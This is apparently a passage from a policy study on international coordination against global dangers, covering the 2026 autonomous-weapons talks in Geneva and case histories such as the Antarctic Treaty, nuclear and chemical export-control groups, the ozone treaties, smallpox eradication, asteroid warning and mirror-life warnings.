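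The review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it to launch negotiations. They had proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The United States had suggested a five-year process with a non-binding result.

A slower proposal, for a binding protocol by 2028, had clear majority support at the start of the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to it. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty.

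| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Same text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
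| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Each concession by the majority was meant to bring in Russia and the United States. At two in the morning, Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions, and the majority gave up both. Løvold blames both powers. According to Antena 3, however, diplomats at the talks thought that Russia was obstructing the negotiations in bad faith and that the American delegates were looking for wording everyone could accept.

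The surviving mandate gives an expert group two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. She has a point, since the experts' previous mandate, from 2023, covered only the elements of a possible instrument. But any member can still block the result in 2028. *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (Africanews, 2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, as saying that governments were "pushing the can down the road".

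The landmine campaigners left this forum within months of its failure. Løvold thinks states serious about autonomous weapons must now do the same. They have enough votes, since 163 states voted for negotiations in October and a two-thirds majority of all UN members is 129. They could take the experts' draft to a separate conference, with or without the General Assembly, and probably have a treaty within a year or two.

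Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatize than mines were. When a child loses a leg to a mine, anyone can see what kind of weapon caused the injury. A News notes that outsiders often can't tell whether a person chose the target of a drone strike. A software update could also turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. Nor can governments prove that they have given up the weapon by destroying a stockpile in front of inspectors.

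The bigger difficulty is that these weapons look useful now, whereas mines seemed to be losing their value in 1997. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complaining that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Two more years of talks will give armies time to build the weapons into their plans, which is a reason both to leave the consensus forum soon and to doubt that signatures would hold in wartime. Ukraine, which Antena 3 lists among the countries open to a new protocol, ratified the landmine ban in 2005, nine years before Russia first invaded it.

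## Case histories: small groups of capable states

No member of the treaty banning nuclear weapons owns one. Other small groups have instead started with the states that hold the relevant technology, territory or market. Most of these groups hoped to control a chokepoint, a step that a dangerous activity requires and that a few states can block. In 1974, for example, a country without a nuclear industry could buy a reactor from only a handful of sellers.

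Great powers helped start nearly all of these groups, so these cases are mainly evidence about whether a few states with real control over a danger can manage it without everyone else.

### Twelve states in Antarctica

In the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claimed parts of Antarctica, and the Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* traces the agreement to a worldwide research programme that began in July 1957. Twelve countries, including both superpowers, worked in Antarctica during the programme, and in 1958 the United States invited the other eleven to negotiate. All twelve signed the treaty on 1 December 1959.

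Countries can sign the Antarctic Treaty without giving up their own territorial claims or recognising anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does can strengthen or weaken its claim. A British station on land that Argentina also claims therefore does not support Britain's claim in law, and Argentina has no legal reason to build another station nearby. As Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains, this lets the parties work on common interests without exposing their differences.

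The treaty also bans military activity, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, and the states that run it may inspect each other's stations at any time. The twelve states gave up little by agreeing to this in 1959, because nobody had found a profitable use for the continent and each superpower cared more about keeping the other's bases out than about building its own. But they deserve some credit for settling the matter while it was easy to do so.

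Any UN member may join the Antarctic Treaty, but only "consultative" parties make decisions. The original twelve parties have that status permanently, while a newcomer has it only as long as it conducts substantial research in Antarctica. This requirement favours rich countries because polar research is expensive. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 46 more countries have joined and 17 of them have gained consultative status, so 29 countries now make decisions and the other 29 only attend meetings. *Non-State Actors, Non-Consultative Parties and their Participation in the Antarctic Treaty* notes that the treaty binds both groups equally.

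In 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that Antarctica belonged to the international community. The consultative parties had just begun private talks on rules for mining there, which made them look like rich states dividing up the minerals among themselves. They also included South Africa, then under apartheid. Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda put Antarctica on the Assembly's agenda in 1983, and from 1985 the Assembly asked the parties to exclude South Africa.

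The parties replied that any UN member could join the treaty, and most of them stopped taking part in the Assembly's votes. But shortly before the Assembly's first debate in 1983, they gave India and Brazil a say in decisions and let members without a say attend a regular meeting for the first time. China and Uruguay gained a say in 1985. In 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining, mainly because Australia and France had refused to ratify the mining agreement. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011, without a say in decisions.

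The criticism probably led the group to admit its most important critics sooner, but it left the two levels of membership in place. Any of the 29 consultative parties can still refuse an applicant consultative status. Opinio Juris' *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (2026) argues that these decisions now depend on geopolitical alignment as well as science. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, argues that the major powers are losing interest, citing a fall in Russia's working papers from three in 2024 to two in 2025 and one in 2026. The evidence is thin, because the United States went from four papers to none and back to four.

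### Seven nuclear suppliers

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a Canadian reactor and heavy water from the United States. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, then chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear countries over a large public conference, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The seven founders of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

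France had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not want to join what might look like a cartel of nuclear "haves". But West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without France. Kissinger won France over by promising that the group would decide everything by consensus.

The founders agreed in 1975 that certain exports would require safeguards, which are inspections to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted full-scope safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country, not just the one it bought. France would not agree, so the founders accepted a weaker set of rules.

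In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) uses newly released British files to argue that the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not really work until the 1990s. It held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991. France feared that more meetings would anger developing countries, and the Carter administration had become preoccupied with reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

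The Americans had some success in that narrower aim, persuading France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. But Pakistan was also pursuing the other route to a bomb, enriching uranium in centrifuges. The engineer A. Q. Khan had brought home designs from a European enrichment company, and Pakistan bought many of the parts as ordinary industrial goods. For example, it wanted inverters, which control the electricity supply to motors in lifts and other machines. Some high-frequency models can also drive centrifuges.

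Britain knew of Pakistan's interest in inverters as early as 1976. In 1978, when Pakistan already had working centrifuges, Britain decided to restrict inverter exports and drew up a list of other possible suppliers. Five countries were known manufacturers and six more were possible ones. British officials thought another ten, including China, India, Eastern European countries and Pakistan itself, could make the inverters if they wished.

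Stewart thinks the group could have coordinated controls on such goods if it had kept meeting. That would probably have helped, but the British list suggests that the fifteen members at the time could not have cut off the supply for long. The group was also still meeting when Pakistan's interest came to light, and it had not seriously discussed goods with both civilian and military uses.

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, brought the suppliers back together. By the spring of 1992 they had agreed on full-scope safeguards and a list of dual-use goods, and France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that August. This is good evidence for the crisis account, although Iraq was not the only reason for these changes. The end of the Cold War had softened France's position, and several suppliers already required full-scope safeguards. Officials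 had also been working on dual-use controls during the 1980s, and the crisis gave them the support to finish.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 member governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Its rules are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own laws. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have chaired the group since 2022 (Tropepi, 2026). All three once had nuclear programmes that worried the group's founders, and South Africa had built nuclear weapons.

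Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, reports that many countries outside the group also follow its rules, partly to comply with a 2004 Security Council resolution. That resolution requires every state to control exports that could help spread weapons of mass destruction. So the small group wrote the detailed standard, but making export controls compulsory required the Security Council's authority over all states.

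### The exception for India

India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, so the 1992 rule shut it out of most nuclear trade. In 2005 the Bush administration promised to end this isolation, and in September 2008 it asked the suppliers, by then 45 governments, for an exemption.

According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, six countries led calls for conditions on the trade, including that it end if India tested another weapon. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out the longest. They gave way after three days of American pressure and a statement from India repeating its promise not to test.

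The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) based the exemption on India's commitments to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, accept inspections of the civilian ones, follow the group's export rules and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. New Zealand said that it expected a test to void the exemption, but no clause ends trade automatically after one. The members must consult if one of them asks, but a single government could stop the group from cutting India off.

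Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, called the Nuclear Suppliers Group's decision to allow nuclear trade with India a "very big step forward" for non-proliferation. Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, called it a serious blow. Rice's view has some merit because inspectors gained access to more Indian reactors and India, which was capable of exporting nuclear technology, promised to do so carefully. But the suppliers had formed the group in response to India's first nuclear test, and they now gave India the main benefit of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without requiring it to join.

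India applied to join the group in 2016, followed by Pakistan. The members discussed the question in Seoul that June but reached no decision (World Nuclear News, *No decision on India's NSG membership*, 2016). CAPSS (2026), an Indian institute, says that most members support India, including the United States, Russia, France and Britain, but that a majority isn't enough. China has been the main opponent. Because the group decides by consensus, China has the same formal veto as New Zealand, but it is much harder to pressure.

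### The Australia Group and the chemical weapons treaty

Australia, a middle power, started the Australia Group. In 1984 UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through legitimate trade, so several governments restricted exports. Their lists of restricted chemicals differed, which made the controls easier to evade, so Australia invited the governments to compare them. Fifteen countries met in Brussels in June 1985. The Australia Group's *History* puts the current membership at 42 countries and the European Union.

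The Australia Group operates without a treaty. Its members agree on lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment, and each government then requires exporters to get a licence to export anything on them. A government normally refuses a licence only if it suspects that the buyer wants the goods for weapons.

The Australia Group's *Background Paper* states that the controls have raised the cost of acquiring chemical weapons and may have deterred some countries, but cannot stop the spread of these weapons in the long run. Iraq, the original target of the controls, kept using chemical weapons until 1988, when it killed thousands of Kurds at Halabja. China has never joined the group, and India, which also has a large chemical industry, joined only in 2018.

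Lee argues in *The Australia Group at 40* that the group and the Chemical Weapons Convention restrain both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine from using chemical or biological weapons. They may have prevented worse attacks, but in 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. Farmers also use chloropicrin to fumigate soil, and Russia can obtain it without approval from the group's members.

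The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and now has 193 members. Negotiations in Geneva were under way before the Australia Group existed, so the convention is not a good example of a small group leading to a nearly universal treaty. Australia helped to finish the negotiations by supplying a complete draft in 1992. *Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, an Australian account, claims that the talks would not otherwise have ended that year. But the superpowers had already done much to make a treaty possible. They agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, and in 1991 the United States dropped its demand to keep a small reserve.

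The treaty then raised the question of whether the group should continue. Article XI promises members the fullest possible trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes, and several developing countries complained that the group's controls broke that promise. In August 1992 the group's members promised to review their controls, aiming to lift them for countries that fully complied with the treaty. Douglas Hogg, a British minister, repeated the promise of a review that November but said Britain would keep effective controls (Hansard (1992)).

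The Australia Group kept its export controls alongside the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1994 it defended them under Article I, which forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons. The argument is good, because signing a treaty doesn't prove that a government will obey it. Syria, for example, joined in 2013 and used sarin again in 2017. But the controls leave about 150 treaty members subject to export lists they had no part in writing.

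### Intercepting weapons at sea

In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. They had to let it go because no law allowed them to seize the cargo. The following May, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative. Its eleven founders were the United States, Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Britain. More than a hundred states have since endorsed its principles.

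Those states promise to search suspect ships under their own flags, to consider letting others do so, and to inspect suspect cargo in their ports. The initiative gives nobody new legal powers, and Vabulas and Snidal note that each government decides case by case whether to take part in an exercise. This makes joining easy, so the long list of supporters is weak evidence of commitment.

Normally, only the country where a ship is registered has authority over it on the high seas, so some of the most useful partners are small states with large shipping registers. The United States has signed separate agreements with Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and others that set out how it can get permission to board their ships. China and Iran have not endorsed the initiative, and cargo from North Korea to Iran can travel by land or air through countries that won't search it.

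The most famous interception came in October 2003, when Germany and Italy diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme two months later, and American officials presented the seizure as a triumph for the initiative. John Wolf, who had run non-proliferation at the State Department, later said the operation was separate from the initiative. Libya had also been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March. The seizure probably strengthened their bargaining position, but the same governments could have carried it out without the initiative.

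In May 2005 Rice said that the United States and its partners had cooperated on eleven successful efforts in the previous nine months, but she gave few details. Vabulas and Snidal credit the initiative with "significant seizures" but do not say how many.

Governments have a good reason for this secrecy, because details could expose an informant or show smugglers which routes to avoid. But it prevents outsiders from checking whether the eleven cases were serious, how many searches found nothing, or whether the navies would have acted anyway. Even the governments involved don't know how many shipments got through. The initiative may also have deterred some smugglers, which would leave no seizure to report. It has probably made some interceptions easier, but nobody outside government can say how many.

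### Two weak climate groups

The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate seemed far more powerful, because its members produced about half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Australia announced it in 2005, and Canada joined in 2007. The United States and Australia, which had both refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, presented the partnership as a practical complement to it.

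Officials and companies formed working groups on cement, steel, coal mining and other industries, where they shared methods and started small projects. The members set no emissions targets. For 2007 the Bush administration asked Congress for $52 million, a tiny sum compared with the cost of replacing power stations. The partnership closed in 2011. Some factories may have become more efficient, but there is no sign that it changed any country's emissions trend.

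The Climate Club is a more interesting failure because it shared its name with a theory, Nordhaus's, that relied on a tariff against outsiders. When Germany led the G7 in 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz persuaded the other members to back a club, but they dropped the tariff and the common carbon price. The United States had no national carbon price, and poorer countries feared protectionism. The club opened in December 2023 with 36 members and a programme of cooperation on cleaner industry, including common standards for low-carbon steel and cement.

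These standards could still be useful, and the club is young. But countries face no penalty for staying out, so the club provides no evidence on whether penalties work. The European Union's carbon border charge is a closer test. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and some other goods have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making those goods, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. A single large market can do this without waiting for a club to agree, though Nordhaus found that charging only for carbon puts little pressure on most countries.

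### When control works

The table compares the six groups on whether members controlled a chokepoint, whether joining brought a benefit, and whether outsiders could supply the same thing.

| Group | Chokepoint | Benefit of joining | Supply from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Access to the continent | Protection for claims, and a vote for active researchers | None |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Reactors and fuel, but not ordinary parts | A say over the rules, shared information and a good reputation | Some, and growing |
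| Australia Group | Some chemicals and equipment | Shared information and a good reputation | Plenty for common chemicals |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | Some ports and shipping registers | Training and American goodwill | Other routes |
| Asia-Pacific Partnership | None | Technical help and small projects | Not relevant, since anyone can emit |
| Climate Club | Large markets, but unused | Technical help | Other markets |

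The members of the Asia-Pacific Partnership produced half of the world's emissions, but they had no means of stopping other countries from emitting. They could cut only their own emissions, and most of them did not want to. The nuclear suppliers, by contrast, could withhold a reactor from another country and lose only a sale. A chokepoint works best when its owners can restrain others while giving up little themselves, which is also why the countries they restrain complain of a cartel.

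The Nuclear Suppliers Group gave up much of what it could offer India when it granted the country an exemption, because India could then buy reactors without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India still wants membership for the status and the influence over future rules, but these are worth less than access to reactors. The Antarctic Treaty parties have been stricter. A country must do research in Antarctica to get a vote, and even that no longer guarantees one.

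Supply from outside the group is the hardest problem because it tends to grow. In 1975 George Vest, the American official responsible for the supplier talks, thought that the new rules closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing weapons technology itself. Pakistan went further and became a supplier. Khan's network had the centrifuge parts on the *BBC China* made at a factory in Malaysia, which was not in the suppliers' group. The network also sold technology to Iran and North Korea. Antarctica does not have this problem because outsiders cannot create more of it.

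Most chokepoints therefore delay the problem instead of solving it, though the delay may be long if the members keep moving their controls as the technology changes. The Australia Group restricts exports of dangerous viruses, for example, but in 2016 scientists in Canada rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, without a sample of the virus. They ordered its DNA in pieces from a company in Germany, and the project cost about $100,000. Companies that make DNA are a possible new chokepoint, but only until laboratories can cheaply make long stretches of it themselves.

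## Case histories: agencies and scientists

International officials helped design about 65 per cent of the organisations in Tana Johnson's sample, but we can't tell from that figure whether officials ever start such efforts themselves. In most of the cases below, scientists or doctors pressed for action and an international agency did much of the organising. An agency can raise a subject with governments, call meetings, draft texts and supply facts that rival governments trust, but it cannot force a major power to do anything.

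### The ozone layer

Supporters of every account cite the ozone treaties as evidence, because the treaties had a coalition of willing states, an energetic agency, a frightening discovery, a great power in favour and, eventually, every country in the world as a member. The order of events helps to distinguish between these accounts.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise high into the atmosphere and damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. In 1977 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan for research and monitoring, which IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* treats as the first step in the international response. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway soon restricted CFC spray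 cans, but each country made its decision separately. It was mainly scientists and UNEP who kept the subject on the international agenda, and UNEP opened treaty talks in the early 1980s, when American interest had faded.

The coalition appeared once those talks were under way. According to *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the treaties, Finland, Norway and Sweden made the first specific proposal to control CFCs in 1983. Canada, Switzerland and the United States then joined them in what became known as the Toronto Group, which wanted a worldwide ban on most CFC spray cans. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity instead. Each side was proposing what it had already done. Several of the Toronto Group's members had given up most CFC spray cans, and European factories had so much spare capacity that a cap would hardly affect them.

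The two sides couldn't agree, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs. It committed members to do research and share information. An expert quoted in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* says that such a convention "starts as an empty shell", which governments fill later with detailed protocols. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) shows that the agency's governing council had already asked in May 1984 for work to continue on a possible CFC protocol.

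Two months after the Vienna conference, three British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had thinned by more than a third each spring. IISD counts this hole, together with Molina and Rowland's research, as a catalyst for the international response. But the discovery can't explain why the talks began, because scientists and UNEP had already begun to respond, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025) notes. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that the hole had little influence on the Montreal negotiations either, because nobody could yet explain it. The expedition that tied it to CFCs announced its results two weeks after governments signed the protocol. The hole must have alarmed ministers and voters, but its clearest effect came in 1990, when governments knew the cause and replaced a partial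 cut with a complete phase-out.

Industry's change of position mattered more in 1987. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had fought regulation for a decade, but in 1986 it and other American producers accepted some international limit. They expected Congress or the courts to restrict them anyway, and preferred rules that also bound their European competitors. DuPont also thought it could sell substitutes within a few years if regulation created a market for them. ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, lists the presence of industry representatives among the reasons the talks succeeded. The archive includes an account by Robert Reinstein, a later chief negotiator.

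Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran UNEP, had no vote and no means of threatening anyone. *Facing a Distant Threat*, his opening speech at Vienna (Tolba 1985), described the convention as the latest of UNEP's efforts to bring countries to broad agreement. In 1987 he worked less openly, inviting the heads of the main delegations to private meetings, first in Geneva and then in Montreal, and giving them his own compromise text to argue over. A government can accept a figure from a neutral official that it would have to refuse from a rival. The Americans had wanted eventual cuts of about 95 per cent, and the Europeans had wanted little more than a freeze. The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The two sides might have reached a compromise without Tolba, but it would probably have taken them longer than nine months.

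The protocol also penalised outsiders, a feature that proved essential in Nordhaus's simulations. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and the restrictions later covered exports of CFCs to non-members and imports of goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. The treaty would take effect only once countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so outsiders would lose access to most of the market immediately. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, is the usual example of a country that joined partly for this reason. This is the best real-world evidence that a club can grow by penalising outsiders, but the penalty only had to outweigh the modest cost of replacing a few chemicals. American officials calculated that the benefits of controls to the United States would exceed the costs even if no other country adopted them, so the case resembled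 Olson's privileged group.

Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* notes that few poorer countries were among the original signatories. China and India expected to need millions of cheap refrigerators and saw no reason to pay more for them because of damage rich countries had done to the ozone layer. A ten-year delay for poorer members had not persuaded them. In London in 1990, the rich countries agreed to pay the extra costs through a fund, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This step was a bargain between large countries that a universal forum made easier, and neither the Toronto Group nor the ozone hole explains it.

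The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018) records that the ozone treaties later became the first that every country ratified. Governments have phased out nearly all production of CFCs. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and it stopped after the authorities there acted. A few years of cheating delayed the ozone layer's recovery a little, but the same cheating could have been fatal with the self-replicating machines that Bostrom contrasted with ozone chemicals.

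The Toronto Group helped by making a concrete proposal, but its case doesn't show what middle powers can do alone. The Nordic countries had been asking for controls before the United States joined them, but had won none.

### Smallpox

The common form of smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it. By 1950 vaccination had eliminated smallpox from Europe and North America, and that year the health organisation for the Americas set out to do the same across the whole hemisphere. The Lasker Foundation's *World Health Organization* reports that within eight years the disease had disappeared from Mexico, Central America and several South American countries. This regional start did not persuade the World Health Assembly, where all the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) vote, and in 1953 the Assembly rejected a global campaign.

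The proposal that succeeded came from a superpower, the Soviet Union. In May 1958 its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, asked the World Health Assembly to eradicate smallpox everywhere, and his government offered 25 million doses of vaccine. According to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*, this was the first Soviet delegation to attend the Assembly since WHO was founded ten years earlier, and it reflected Nikita Khrushchev's new policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) describes intense diplomacy around the proposal, which passed by majority vote.

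Governments then gave the programme almost no money. Origins, a history magazine at Ohio State University, puts WHO's smallpox budget at around $100,000 a year. Even so, between 1959 and 1966 the share of the world's people living where smallpox was endemic fell from 59 to 31 per cent, mostly because countries vaccinated their own populations. Smallpox remained endemic in the countries least able to do that.

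In 1966 the World Health Assembly considered paying for an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox, at a cost to WHO of about $2.4 million a year. WHO's director-general, Marcelino Candau, opposed the plan because he expected it to fail and to discredit the organisation, whose malaria campaign was already in trouble. The budget passed by two votes, so a majority of governments pushed WHO into its most famous success against its director-general's wishes. Work that such histories attribute to an agency may have been done by one small office inside it.

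Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, led that office, which had only about ten staff in Geneva. Carroll (2016) puts the toll of smallpox when the office began at up to two million deaths and 15 million infections a year. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in every affected country, but in dense populations the virus kept circulating among the unvaccinated.

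A shortage of vaccine in Nigeria in late 1966 led William Foege, an American doctor, to try a method that used less of it. He used missionaries' radios to locate cases, then vaccinated the people around each one. Surveillance and containment, as the method became known, suited smallpox unusually well because the virus infected only humans, nearly every case produced a visible rash, and vaccination a few days after exposure could still prevent the disease. Teams showed villagers a photograph of the rash, offered rewards for reports, isolated each patient and vaccinated everyone the patient might have met. In India more than 100,000 health workers searched house to house. The country recorded 188,003 cases in 1974, 1,436 in 1975 and none in 1976.

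The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. WHO then had to prove that the disease was gone, which took two more years of searching and an independent commission that countries would trust. The commission concluded in December 1979 that smallpox had been eradicated, and the World Health Assembly declared this in May 1980. Governments could then safely stop vaccinating, which they would hardly have done if only the United States or the Soviet Union had assured them that the disease was gone.

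CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* gives three reasons why the superpowers worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War: WHO acted as a go-between, eradication served each country's own interests, and their health experts cooperated well. Both countries had much to gain. The United States was spending around $150 million a year to protect itself from a disease it no longer had, and a traveller had brought smallpox from India to Moscow as recently as 1960. The Soviet Union eventually supplied more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States paid for much of the work in western and central Africa. WHO's team of ten in Geneva could not have replaced either contribution. Eradication fails if one country fails, so a coalition limited to one side of the Cold War would have left the virus circulating on the other.

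Once smallpox was gone, the two powers no longer needed WHO's help. They hold the last known stocks of the virus, at laboratories in Atlanta and Russia. The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* reports that WHO planned to destroy both stocks in 1993, but delayed under pressure from the United States and other developed countries, which wanted them for research. Lim's (2011) *WHA defers to 2014 decision on smallpox virus stocks destruction* describes a later Assembly that refused an American request to endorse keeping the stocks and postponed the decision again. WHO inspects the laboratories and reviews the research, but it can't order either country to destroy its stocks.

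There was also a worse failure, unknown to WHO at the time. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, the Soviet Union produced tonnes of smallpox virus as a weapon after helping to eradicate the disease. If he is right, the government that proposed the eradication campaign also exploited the world's declining immunity.

### Asteroids

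Astronomers had warned of asteroid impacts for decades before the UN's space office (UNOOSA) held a conference in New York in 1995 to alert governments to the threat (UN News, 2013). In 2001 the UN's committee on outer space set up an expert group called Action Team 14. A UNOOSA presentation (2013) describes such teams as open-ended groups of "interested countries". Action Team 14 was a coalition of the willing inside a universal body. Any member could take part, those that did wrote the proposals, and the full committee approved the result by consensus.

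The experts took eleven years to produce their final report, COPUOS's *Near-Earth objects, 2012-2013* (2012), which is dated 17 December 2012. A UN subcommittee met to consider it on 11 February 2013, and on the fifth day of the meeting a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring about 1,500 people. The recommendations passed that month, and the General Assembly welcomed them in December. They had already been written when the meteor exploded, so the case fits Friedman's description of a crisis speeding up an idea that somebody has already prepared.

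Two bodies resulted, and both first met in early 2014. The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and analysts. Its other tasks, according to SpaceNews, are to agree on terms for informing the public and to help disaster managers prepare for an impact. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings space agencies together to study how to deflect an asteroid. Governments insisted that neither body draw on the UN's regular budget, according to the Secure World Foundation (2014), so NASA and the European Space Agency helped organise the founding meetings.

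Most of the facts also come from one country, the United States. *Near Earth Objects* (2014), a presentation by Lindley Johnson, the head of NASA's asteroid programme, lists 10,591 known near-Earth asteroids as of February 2014, 1,454 of them potentially hazardous. The UN gives these findings a recognised route to other governments, but it couldn't easily replace them if Congress cut the funding.

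The first real test began on 27 December 2024, when a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid called 2024 YR4. It was somewhere between 40 and 90 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city. By late January the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 per cent, the level at which the network notifies the UN, and on 29 January 2025 the network issued its first such warning. The mission planners discussed the asteroid at their meeting in early February and decided to wait for better data, since nearly eight years remained.

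NASA's estimate rose to 3.1 per cent on 18 February and fell almost to zero within a week. Such estimates usually rise before they fall, because each new observation narrows the range of places where the asteroid might be. While the Earth is still within that range, it takes up a growing share of it, and the probability rises. Once the range no longer includes the Earth, the probability collapses. Because governments received the same figures from the network and the agencies behind it, there was little dispute and no panic.

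The test ended before anyone had to decide whether to deflect the asteroid. The possible points of impact ran from northern South America across Africa to South Asia, through many countries that could not launch a deflection mission. If the probability had kept rising, the United States or China might have offered to deflect the asteroid, but a partly successful attempt could have moved the impact from one country to another. The planning group can only advise on that choice. No rule obliges a space power to fly a mission, or to get the consent of the countries along the path before it does.

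### A warning before the danger exists

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist of "left-handed" amino acids. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists, but Glickstein (2026) and colleagues at the research organisation RAND write in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to develop such a bacterium in ten to thirty years.

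In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* summarises their argument. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect them either, and most antibiotics would probably fail. Mirror bacteria could feed on fewer nutrients, but if they found enough, they might spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Several of the 38 had once hoped to build such an organism, which made the warning more persuasive.

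Not every scientist accepts the case in full. AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, quotes one critic who thought the warning neglected the immune system's ability to respond, the complexity of what makes a bacterium dangerous and the many drugs available against it. Some of the predictions can't be settled without making the organism. But a 2025 independent review by Germany's biological safety committee supported the main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank.

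The meetings and UN statements that followed offered only advice. At Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 people signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. ECOticias lists further conferences in Paris and Manchester, and others took place in Washington and, in September 2026, in Singapore. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. WHO published answers to common questions in February 2026, and in March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to work out rules.

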